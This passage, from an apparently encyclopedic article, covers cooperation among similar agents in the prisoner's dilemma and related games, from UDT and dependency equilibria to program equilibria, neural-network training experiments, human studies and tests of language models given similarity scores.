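One critic found the example contrived because the optimisers have fixed code, and cooperation would collapse if they could all change it secretly. Dai disagreed, arguing that an optimiser considering a switch to causal reasoning should assume that the others would switch too. It would then compare 3f with 1 again and would not switch.

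The same critic suggested that the defector gains from being different, whatever decision theory it uses, and that a UDT agent with slightly different code from the rest might defect too. Dai replied that supporters of UDT hope the agents' choices stay sufficiently linked despite small, or even large, differences in code. If they do, near-copies have no reason to exploit one another.

### Evolutionary success and the agent's own values

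The comparison changes if payoffs determine the future number of each kind of agent. A population of joint optimisers who cannot recognise their partners is not evolutionarily stable, because a rare defector earns 4 while the optimisers earn 3. Defectors spread until the optimisers' share drops to 1/3 or below. The optimisers then defect too, so everyone earns 1 and selection stops. This lets the optimisers survive, whereas unconditional cooperators would die out.

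A population of defectors is more secure. A rare optimiser in it also defects and earns the same as everyone else, so its numbers change only by chance. This agrees with Alger and Weibull's theorem, in which random matching gives a σ of zero and favours selfish behaviour. Dai therefore considers causal decision theory more evolutionarily stable than UDT when agents cannot see one another's theories.

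One reply is that an agent can choose well by its own values and still lose an evolutionary contest. A UDT agent that wanted to keep up with its rivals could defect and do just as well as them. Suppose that each payoff is a number of offspring of the same kind as their parent, and that optimisers start at 90% of the population. If they cooperate whenever f is above 1/3, after eight generations their share falls to about 25%, but there are about 278 times as many of them as at the start. If they had always defected, they would have kept their 90% share, but their number would not have grown. Cooperating is therefore much better than defecting for agents that value the number of their descendants, but much worse for those that value their share of the population.

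In this example, the population can grow without limit. If agents compete for a fixed territory, a smaller share means fewer descendants. If defectors would use their extra resources to take over the world, the optimisers have more at stake than the payoffs in the table. They should include these later losses in their calculation, and may then defect from the start. The reply works best when nothing after the game matters to the players.

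*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning in such games made the language model Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to causal decision theory.

### When players can recognise one another

If the optimisers can recognise their partners, they cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. They earn 3f + (1 − f), or 1 + 2f, while defectors earn 1. The optimisers are therefore ahead whenever f is above zero, and a defector who becomes a recognisable optimiser gains 2f. The physicists Alex Morozov and Alexander Feigel studied recognition without using UDT. According to Rutgers University (2026), they found that cooperation can emerge in the prisoner's dilemma without special rules or genetic ties, provided a player's strategy depends on the opponent's identity.

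Recognition is less effective when it is unreliable. Suppose that each player receives a signal of the partner's type that is right 90% of the time, and that the optimisers adopt whichever policy gives them the highest average payoff. Defectors ignore their signals. The standard payoffs give these results:

| Share of optimisers | Optimisers' best policy | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3% | Always defect | Neither |
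| 5.3% to 6.25% | Follow the signal | Defectors |
| 6.25% to 82% | Follow the signal | Optimisers |
| Above 82% | Always cooperate | Defectors |

Surprisingly, defectors earn more again in the last row. When defectors are rare, most warnings are false alarms about other optimisers, and heeding them loses more through broken cooperation than it saves by guarding against defectors. The optimisers therefore ignore the signal. Under selection, they would spread to about 82% and stay near that level, with a permanent minority of defectors exploiting them.

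The range in which optimisers are ahead shrinks as the signals become less accurate, and it disappears once accuracy falls to two thirds. Optimisers who are a small minority need more accurate signals to get ahead of the defectors, and at 1% of the population they need signals that are right about 98% of the time.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* has FDT compete with causal decision theory in an evolutionary setting. A commenter in the online discussion *paper fdt in an evolutionary environment* objects that the paper leaves out evidential decision theory. An evidential agent would also cooperate with a partner whose choice was likely enough to match its own. If FDT beat causal agents, that would therefore show the value of cooperating with similar partners, which is not unique to FDT.

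Even perfect recognition may not protect optimisers in games with more than two players. Suppose that Omega repeatedly picks three agents at random and lets each read the others' source code. Defecting gives an agent 2 children. Cooperating gives it none, but gives each of the other two agents 3. An agent can't help one of the others without helping both.

In a group of three optimisers, all cooperate and have 6 children each. Two optimisers grouped with a defector also cooperate, because each then has 3 children instead of 2, while the defector has 8. An optimiser grouped with two defectors defects, and all three have 2. Averaged over all groups, optimisers have more children than defectors when optimisers are less than half the population, and fewer when they are more than half. The population therefore settles at half optimisers and half defectors, with an average of 3.5 children per agent,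 even though every agent knows whom it is facing.

CliqueBots adapted to this game cooperate only when both partners are CliqueBots, and over time they crowd out both optimisers and defectors. In a mixed group, they give up the third child that an optimiser would gain by cooperating, which denies the defector six extra children. The optimisers could adopt the same rule, but each would have fewer children in mixed groups, and in this example they care only about how many children they themselves have.

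## How an agent could learn how alike its partner is

In the examples so far, the agent knew its copy weight or how many of its possible partners were similar. A real agent has to estimate these numbers. The copy weight depends on how the partner's choice varies with the agent's, so the agent needs joint beliefs about its own choice and its partner's.

### One distribution over both choices

In a Nash equilibrium, a player's own choice is no evidence about what the other player will do. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Casual Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, dropped this assumption. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a joint distribution p, which assigns a probability to every pair of actions. A player considering action a expects the partner to choose b with the conditional probability p(b | a). The distribution is an equilibrium if every action that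 has a positive probability gives the highest value of

Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions, and if the same is true for the partner.

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) extends the definition to players who are certain of their choice. It treats certainty as the limit of distributions that give every pair of actions some probability. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 98.98%, both defect with probability 1%, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.01%. The expected payoff is then almost 3 for cooperating and about 1.03 for defecting. Cooperating remains better as the probability of joint defection shrinks toward zero and the mismatch probabilities shrink faster still, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

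Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. There are infinitely many others. For example, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 1/6. A player's partner then cooperates with probability 2/3 if the player does and 1/3 if not, so both actions have an expected payoff of 2 and neither player has a reason to change. A similar equilibrium exists for every probability x of cooperating, and it gives each player an expected payoff of 1 + 2x. Whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1, the copy weight is exactly 1/3, the threshold found earlier.

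Spohn also proves that any pair of actions qualifies if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. The game of chicken described earlier has a Nash equilibrium in which each driver swerves about 95% of the time and expects a payoff of about −0.05. Both drivers get 0 if both swerve, so that outcome qualifies. The two outcomes where only one driver swerves also qualify because they are Nash equilibria themselves, leaving the crash as the only outcome that doesn't.

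*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a "substantial dimensional gap" between the set of Nash equilibria and the larger set of dependency equilibria. Mathematicians can narrow this gap by drawing a graph of the players and allowing only the dependencies it encodes. This helps little with two players, because the graph either links them or doesn't. A dependency equilibrium therefore shows which choices are consistent with a given dependence, but not how much dependence an agent should expect.

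Spohn argues that players can hold such beliefs without thinking they can influence each other, because their choices may have a common cause. An agent's beliefs and desires cause its action, and two players may have formed theirs together. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of the two prisoners in the original story, who committed many crimes together before the police separated them. A causal decision theorist would object that a choice counts as an intervention, which cuts the action off from its earlier causes. Spohn and his co-authors answer that decision theory itself has to treat an action as the result of the agent's beliefs and desires.

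They also distinguish their idea from the better-known correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator picks a pair of actions and tells each player only their own action. A player told to cooperate expects the partner to act the same way whether or not the player obeys. In the prisoner's dilemma that player therefore defects, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

Spohn and colleagues describe simple procedures for revising beliefs that can bring players to a shared dependency equilibrium. However, Spohn acknowledges that players are free to break the dependence, in which case they defect. If so, a shared history is not enough to determine the copy weight, which also depends on whether each player intends to maintain the dependence.

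### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains in more detail where such beliefs could come from. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An embedded Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes both its environment and its own policy. It predicts its own actions along with everything else and updates on both, so its own action can be evidence about other agents.

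A simple example is the siblings described earlier, who each cooperate with probability 0.9 if both are trusting and 0.1 if both are wary. An embedded agent would treat the two upbringings as two possible universes. Supposing that it cooperates makes the trusting universe more likely, which produces the copy weight of 0.64.

The paper measures how closely an agent's beliefs tie its own policy to its environment, and calls this the degree of functional similarity. For a policy π and an environment ν, it is

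log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior probability. If this is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. In the example it is 1 bit, because knowing the agent's policy would settle which environment it was in. It would still be 1 bit if the probabilities of cooperating were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, but the copy weight would be only 0.04. An agent can therefore have a high degree of functional similarity with its partner and still have little reason to cooperate.

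The paper also defines two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agents do. The beliefs may include a link with the other agent. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from the actions they don't take.

In repeated games where players see one another's moves, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium. The proof requires that each agent initially gives the true universe nonzero probability and never completely rules out any of its own actions. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium. Players with different algorithms will often start with different beliefs, in which case only the first result applies.

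### A record of matching moves

The paper gives an example in which two agents discover that they are alike. They are exact copies but don't know it at first. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about its payoff in the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Each agent has a prior over deterministic policies for the repeated game. It assigns probability α to a single policy, drawn from this prior, controlling both players, and probability 1 − α to the players' policies being two independent draws.

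Since the agents are in fact copies, they make the same move in every round. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made one player's moves so far. The record of both players' moves then has probability m if they are copies and m² if they are independent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are copies is now

p = αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This p serves as the copy weight in the weighted rule for a single round. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates when p is above 1/2. This is the same as the condition

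α > m / (1 + m).

With the standard payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, p only has to exceed 1/3, and the condition becomes α > m / (2 + m).

Before the first round there is no record, so m is 1 and p equals α. An agent with α below 1/2 therefore defects, and so does its copy. Their matching moves rule out the policies that would have cooperated, which lowers m and raises p.

For example, suppose α is 0.25 and policies with 20% of the prior weight always defect against a partner who always defects. In each round, half by weight of the other policies that are still defecting switch to cooperating. After k rounds of mutual defection, m is 0.2 + 0.8/2ᵏ.

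| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy (p) | Advantage of cooperating | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.29 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.09 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | +0.05 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate in the fourth round. Policies that defect exactly three times and then cooperate have 5% of the prior weight, so this match lowers m to 0.05 and raises p to 0.87. Further matches can't raise m, so the agents cooperate from then on. With the standard payoffs, they would have started cooperating in the second round.

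The fourth match is much stronger evidence than the first three. Two strangers may easily both defect, since many policies do, but they would rarely both switch to cooperating in the same round.

While both agents keep defecting, m can't fall below 0.2, so they never cooperate unless α is above 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. An agent that starts with α = 0.1 never raises p above 0.36, however long the record grows. It and its copy defect in every round and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

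The same record of matching moves also fits the mistaken theory that the agent's own cooperation causes its partner's, so the agent can't use it to tell which explanation is right. The paper describes an ordinary Bayesian agent that holds this mistaken theory, giving probability α to an environment that copies its move within the same round. This agent switches to cooperation at the same point as the embedded agent.

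### Does simplicity favour similar partners?

The outcome depends heavily on α, so the agent needs a reason for its starting value. The paper appeals to Occam's razor. A universe containing two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one containing two different agents of similar complexity, because a single description covers both. The paper concludes that a prior favouring short descriptions should have a large α.

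This comparison exaggerates the advantage of copies because it includes only one pair of different agents. Suppose there are 1,024 equally simple policies, so specifying one takes 10 bits. A universe with two copies of a particular policy takes 10 bits to specify. A universe with that policy and a particular different one takes 20, so it is 1,024 times less probable. But there are 1,023 possible different partners, and together they are about as probable as the copy. This suggests an α of about 1/2, before allowing for the few extra bits needed to state whether the second agent is a copy.

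That would be enough in the example above. With α = 1/2, the two actions tie in the first round, and even if the agents break the tie by defecting, they cooperate from the second round on. The simplicity argument is therefore a good reason not to make α tiny, though it only weakly supports being confident that the partner is a copy.

The argument also extends to agents that are only partly alike. If two 100-bit programs share 90 bits, a description of both needs about 110 bits instead of 200. The paper treats such programs as functionally similar and proves that a universal simplicity prior always expects some similarity between an agent and its environment. But any shared code shortens the description, even code irrelevant to the game.

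The worked example assumes that the partner is either an exact copy or an independent draw, so it leaves out partial similarity. Two copies of a deterministic policy that have seen the same matching record must make the same move, so one mismatch reduces p to zero and the agent defects from then on. If a partner matches the agent in 99% of rounds, the chance of 100 rounds without a mismatch is only about 37%, so the agent will probably start defecting within 100 rounds even though the partner is almost always like it.

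An agent could add the hypothesis that its partner is a near-copy that matches it 90% of the time. If a stranger would match half the time, each match multiplies the odds that the partner is a near-copy by 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2. Starting from even odds, nine matches and one mismatch bring the odds to about 40 to 1.

Unrelated players often make the same move more than half the time. If each defects in 95% of rounds, they match in about 90% of them, just as near-copies would. To distinguish dependence from a shared habit, the agent needs rounds in which its own moves vary, so it can check whether its partner's moves vary with them, and an agent that always defects has no such rounds.

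The paper proves that an embedded agent's predictions are, on average, at least as good as those of an agent that ignores similarity but otherwise has the same prior. However, this average weights universes by the embedded agent's own prior, so the result is no reassurance to someone who doubts that prior. In universes where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the embedded agent may learn more slowly than the agent that ignores similarity.

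### Beliefs that the players never test

Some researchers argue that the copy weight is subjective and that experience may never correct it. An agent needs one probability for what its partner does if the agent cooperates and another for what its partner does if the agent defects. The agent takes only one of these actions, so it gets evidence about only one of the probabilities. On this view, there is no fact about what the partner would have done if the agent's algorithm had returned the other output.

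Suppose that Alice and Bob have similar algorithms, but past experience has led each to believe that their choices are unrelated. Both defect, and each sees the other defect, as expected, so nothing refutes their belief. If they had believed that their choices were closely linked, both would have cooperated, and nothing would have refuted that belief either.

The agents with α = 0.1 are stuck in the same way, although they could escape by cooperating once. After three rounds of mutual defection, each thinks the other is a copy with probability 0.27, so it expects to lose about 0.46 by cooperating. But if it did cooperate, its copy would too, and this unusual match would raise that probability to 0.69, which is enough to start permanent cooperation. The agents don't try this because they care only about the current round.

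An agent that cared about later rounds would have some reason to experiment by cooperating. But if each agent chose its experimental rounds at random, independently of the other, the two would usually cooperate in different rounds. Each would then see its partner defect and wrongly conclude that the partner was not a copy. The experiment works only if both agents follow the same schedule.

Experiments may also look too dangerous. The paper proves that in a more general setting, where agents have to learn their payoffs as well as their partners' behaviour, any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never make a change that would show it was wrong.

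An agent that cooperates because it overestimates its similarity to its partner gets immediate evidence of the mistake if the partner defects. Underestimating similarity is harder to correct, because if the agent defects as a result, nothing in the game shows the mistake.

The subjectivity argument is weaker for exact copies than for partly similar players. Whether two programs are identical is a fact that an agent able to read both could check. No comparable fact settles the copy weight between two different programs. Alice could learn from Bob's code what it will do, but not what it would have done if her own code had returned something else.

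### Partners that nobody can observe

The problem is worst when players can never observe each other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that an agent can benefit by cooperating with similar agents in parts of the universe too distant to contact. If the universe is large enough, some of these agents probably reason much as humans do but have different values. Each side might do better by spending some of its resources on the other's goals, if doing so is evidence that the other does the same.

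*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models this using dependency equilibria. The joint distribution over the players' choices describes their beliefs, because players who randomised separately would act independently. Treutlein extends Spohn's result to many players who are uncertain about one another's values, proving that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. If the players' choices are independent, only the Nash equilibria remain. When each player's contributions add up, the Nash equilibria are the outcomes in which all players pursue only their own values.

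In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally common types of player with different values. A player who compromises produces 2 units of value for each type, while a selfish player produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. With only one other player, being selfish is better even if both players' choices match, because it is worth 4.5 on average and compromising is worth 4. With ten other players whose choices all match, compromising is better, because it is worth 22 and being selfish is worth 18 on average.

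Treutlein represents partial dependence by dividing each type into cooperators, whose choices depend on one another, and everyone else, whose choices are independent of theirs. If a player is unsure how similar another player is, it assigns a probability to the other being a cooperator, which reduces the weight of the other player's type in the calculation.

Suppose each of the ten others is a cooperator with probability s. By compromising, a player gives up 1 and expects to lose another 5s because cooperators of its own type compromise too. It expects to gain 10s from cooperators of the other type, so compromising is better when s is above 0.2. With many more players, the player's own sacrifice hardly matters, and even a very small s is enough. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copy weight has to reach 1/3 however many other pairs are playing.

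In a large world, the deciding factor is whether players of the other type are as likely to be cooperators as players of one's own type. If all players of one's own type are certain to be cooperators and there are ten other players, those of the other type must be cooperators with probability above 0.6. This threshold falls only to 1/2 as the number of players grows. Agents with different values may well reason differently, so a player can't assume that the two probabilities are equal.

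Like the prior with α, this model treats a partly similar agent as one that may be either fully linked or not linked at all. Treutlein doubts that the choices of non-cooperators would be independent. He also thinks it is too restrictive to assume that all players share the same beliefs about one another's actions, unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes their beliefs converge. Distant agents never interact, so they can't build up a record of matching moves.

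Two people who disagree about how strongly a distant agent's choice depends on theirs can't settle the matter by watching the agent, but they can compare the methods behind their estimates. Each could use their method to predict the answers to other problems, such as the outputs of programs they haven't yet run, and they could then give more weight to the method that did better. This assumes that a method that works on problems whose answers can be checked also works for choices that nobody makes. Studying the distant agent too closely is risky, because if they worked out what it will do, their own choice would no longer be evidence about its choice, and they would have no reason to compromise.

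## Equilibria and experiments with partly similar players

Agents that have to estimate how similar they are can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The problem changes if they can observe their similarity and each has a self-interested designer who chooses its policy before the game begins. A designer who changes a policy also changes what the other agent observes, and so may change how that agent acts. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore ask which pairs of policies are best responses to each other.

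### Programs that read or run each other

In a program game, each designer submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. Two CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, form an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. If one designer submits any other program instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that designer gets at most 1 instead of 3. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games in 2004. Under this theorem, an equilibrium exists for every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when the others try to keep their payoff low, which is 1 in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

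Like CliqueBot, the programs Tennenholtz used cooperate only if the partner's text matches their own exactly. FairBot tolerates differences in code, but it relies on proofs, and it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more practical program. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates its partner and copies the simulated move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the real players. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 programs on average.

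The designers can use different code and different values of ε, because the program responds only to its partner's behaviour. Suppose that the partner is some other program that cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and in the standard dilemma the partner earns

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

This rises with x whenever ε is below 2/3, so the partner's designer does best by making the partner always cooperate. Unlike PrudentBot, Oesterheld's program does not exploit partners that cooperate unconditionally.

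Programs that simulate their partners run into problems when there are three players. A program that simulates each of its two partners with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the simulations may never end. Simulating one partner at random avoids this, but the program may then be unable to determine whom to punish, because a simulated player 2 might be defecting only to punish player 3.

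*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by having each program first draw a round number, as if the players were in the middle of a repeated game. A program in the first round acts without simulating anyone. A program in a later round simulates all the players in the earlier rounds and responds to what they did. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any feasible payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs. Without a shared source, simulation cannot support all of Tennenholtz's outcomes, but a folk theorem still holds in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff.

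### One number for the difference

Players can rarely read each other's code in full. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead studies difference games, in which each designer submits a policy and each policy sees a single number before choosing its action. The number is a noisy measure of how differently the two policies make the present decision.

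Under the simplest useful policy, a player cooperates only if the number it sees is at most a threshold θ. Such policies differ only in their thresholds, so the difference between two of them is |θ₁ − θ₂|. Each player sees this difference plus its own random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, so the true difference is 1/4. Player 1 cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. Player 2 cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 if its partner cooperates, plus 1 if it defects. Player 1 therefore expects 3 × 1/2 + 3/4 = 2.25, and player 2 expects 3 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25. These thresholds are not an equilibrium, because player 2's designer could raise its expected payoff to 2 by lowering its threshold to 1/2.

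If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3. Suppose that player 1's designer lowers its threshold by a small amount d. Player 1 now sees larger numbers and also tolerates less, so its chance of defecting rises to 2d. Player 2 only sees larger numbers, so its chance of defecting rises to d. Player 1 then expects

3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d,

which is less than before. Lowering the threshold further costs even more. Raising it above 1 makes player 2 defect more often and gains nothing, since player 1 still always cooperates. Thresholds of 1 and 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

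Any threshold t between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both designers choose it. Each player then cooperates with probability t and earns 1 + 2t. Two policies that always defect are an equilibrium too. The payoffs cover the same range as in Spohn's dependency equilibria, but these designers don't treat their choices as evidence about each other. Instead, a designer who lowers a threshold causes the other player to see a bigger difference. The policies must keep to their thresholds, because a player that best-responded after seeing the difference would defect.

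More noise doesn't have to prevent cooperation. If the noise becomes ten times as large, the designers can make the thresholds ten times as large, and nothing else changes. The shape of its distribution matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, no equilibrium has both players cooperating with certainty. If the noise follows a bell curve and a partner's cooperation is worth 2 instead of 3, the players cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

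Oesterheld and colleagues also consider players who can sometimes fake a reading of zero. Suppose that each reading is genuine with probability p and otherwise shows zero. Against a partner with a threshold of 1, a policy that always defects earns 1 + 3(1 − p). This exceeds the payoff of 3 from full cooperation only when p is below 1/3, so full cooperation can survive even if up to two thirds of readings are faked.

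### Which outcomes similarity selects

A pair of strategies can occur in an equilibrium of a difference game, under some measure of difference, exactly when it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. This result, the folk theorem for difference games, assumes that designers can submit any threshold policy, including ones that play mixed strategies on either side of the threshold. The measure need only take the values 0 and 1. For any pair of strategies that meets the minimax condition, one can choose two policies that play those strategies at a reading of 0 and punish at a reading of 1, and define the measure to be 0 when those two policies meet and 1 otherwise.

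One number can therefore support as many outcomes as full access to source code. But a measure built this way may have little to do with similarity. It could support an outcome where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. In the standard dilemma, the first player would get 2 and the second about 3.33.

The uniqueness theorem rules out such lopsided outcomes under stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The measure must treat the two players alike, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than its own copy does. High readings must also be uninformative, meaning a designer can always make a policy look as different as possible from its partner's while having it play any chosen strategy.

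Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, mainly because a designer who was getting less than the other could usually gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. All such equilibria also have the same payoffs, since otherwise one would be better for both players than another.

The standard prisoner's dilemma satisfies the conditions on the game, but chicken and the stag hunt do not. Oesterheld and colleagues show a problem in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators must also settle who gives way, and get either 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. Similarity leads them to cooperate, but either division of the payoffs is an equilibrium. Dai's game with payoffs of 4 and 5 has the same problem. The measure's symmetry also matters. If player 2 sometimes sees a difference between exact copies while player 1 never does, player 2 sometimes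 defects without losing player 1's cooperation, and so earns more despite having worse information.

### Training networks to cooperate with their like

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning can find cooperative equilibria in a harder case than threshold policies, which have only one number to adjust. They devised a prisoner's dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' chosen functions are to each. Both players get −1 if they both fully cooperate and −5 if they both fully defect. The players were neural networks with 8,964 parameters each. Each network received the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise.

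The researchers first trained each network separately to maximise

V(π, π) + V(π, π′),

where V is the network's payoff, π is its policy and π′ is a randomly generated policy. The first term rewards joint optimisation with a copy, and the second rewards best response to a stranger. This is the weighted rule with equal weights, except that the network can see how different its partner is. It does not have to settle on one compromise action for both cases. In all 28 runs, it learned to cooperate at low readings and move gradually toward defection at high ones.

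The two networks then took turns adjusting their policies to do better against each other. In 26 of the 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation. The mean payoff over all runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average. In 26 control runs without pretraining, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with a mean payoff of −5.257. Cooperating with similar partners raises a player's payoff only if the partner also responds to similarity, so networks without pretraining had no incentive to start doing so.

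Best-response training also reduced cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but cooperation quickly fell somewhat once each network was trained to increase its own payoff. The pretrained networks were not in equilibrium, since close to half of the small random changes tested on them raised the changed network's payoff. After best-response training, 10,000 such changes to each network produced no improvement in any successful run except one, where three changes raised the payoff slightly.

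A likely cause is that pretraining included exact copies and random strangers but no near-copies that defected slightly more. A network could do well in pretraining and still cooperate too much with slightly different players. In the threshold example, player 1 gains 2d by lowering its threshold and loses 3d because its partner cooperates less. If the partner's cooperation fell only half as fast, player 1 would lose 1.5d and come out 0.5d ahead. A policy for near-copies therefore has to reduce cooperation quickly enough that a player can't gain from a small departure, and maximising the two pretraining terms does not guarantee this.

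The researchers also tried a method in which each learner anticipates how its own changes will affect its partner's learning. It sometimes found similar policies without pretraining, but changing the random seed often made it fail.

### People who think their partners are like them

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed that people use perceived similarity in much the same way. In his theory, they estimate how likely a partner is to make the same choice as they do, and they cooperate if that estimate exceeds the game's match-probability threshold. In earlier experiments, cues such as similar personality traits or matching choices increased cooperation in one-shot games.

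Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, tested the theory on 504 students. Each pair first sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or a tossed coin. They saw each other's answers for six sequences. Then, in separate cubicles, they played one game for money. After choosing, but before learning the result, each student rated how closely the other's thinking resembled their own.

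The pairs played versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or battle of the sexes. In battle of the sexes, both players do better by choosing differently than by choosing alike, but each wants the role with the higher payoff. The table shows how many players cooperated, grouped first by the game's threshold and then by the players' own ratings of similarity.

| Game | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.61 | Threshold about 0.83 | Low similarity rating | High similarity rating |
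|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | – | 73.6% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Chicken | 95.2% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |
| Battle of the sexes | 80% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 44.8% | 62.0% |

Both patterns fit the theory, but each has other possible explanations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters raised the threshold by increasing the payoff for mutual defection from 4 to 12. This also increased what a cooperator lost against a defector from 3 to 11, which could discourage people who never thought about similarity. Because players rated their partners after choosing, those who had cooperated may also have assumed that their partners thought as they did.

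The results also do not show that cooperating earned players more. In the prisoner's dilemma with the lower threshold, the payoffs were 20, 16, 4 and 1. If partners' choices were independent, a cooperator could expect about 12.0 and a defector about 15.8. Cooperation was the better choice only for players whose resemblance to their partner affected what both of them chose. The ratings correlated at 0.37 with the number of matching guesses, so they had some basis in fact, but similar guesses about coins and basketball are weak evidence that choices in a different task are linked.

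### Language models with a similarity score

Recent language models usually defect in one-shot dilemmas when nobody mentions similarity, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similarity score would change this. They told nine models that another agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also told the models that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent had the same information. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which cooperation is better than defection only if the copy weight exceeds 1/2. Each model made ten choices at each score.

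| Model | Choices as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

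The models' written reasoning included arguments from both sides of the dispute about symmetry. Many treated the score as a copy weight and assumed that an independent partner would defect. Others argued, like Binmore, that two players who reason alike will both see that defection dominates. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave this argument for defecting at a score of 100%. Gemma used both arguments in different runs at a score of 60%, so runs of one model on the same prompt may not match. If two instances of Claude Haiku 4.5 each independently cooperate 70% of the time at a score of 80%, they make the same choice 58% of the time.

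The models' reasons were mostly selfish. Nearly all mentioned the model's own payoff, and few mentioned the total for both players. The models' choices also changed with the payoffs roughly as the weighted rule predicts. Under this rule, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 lowers the required copy weight from 50% to 20%. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

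Other changes had effects the rule does not predict. When the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated. In a three-player game where each contribution grows by half and everyone shares the result equally, the required copy weight is still 1/2, but DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42%.

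To describe the models' reasoning, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which no player expects to gain by switching strategy, given a probability b that the partner makes the same switch. With two players, Alger and Weibull's homo moralis satisfies the same condition when κ equals b, although b represents a belief here.

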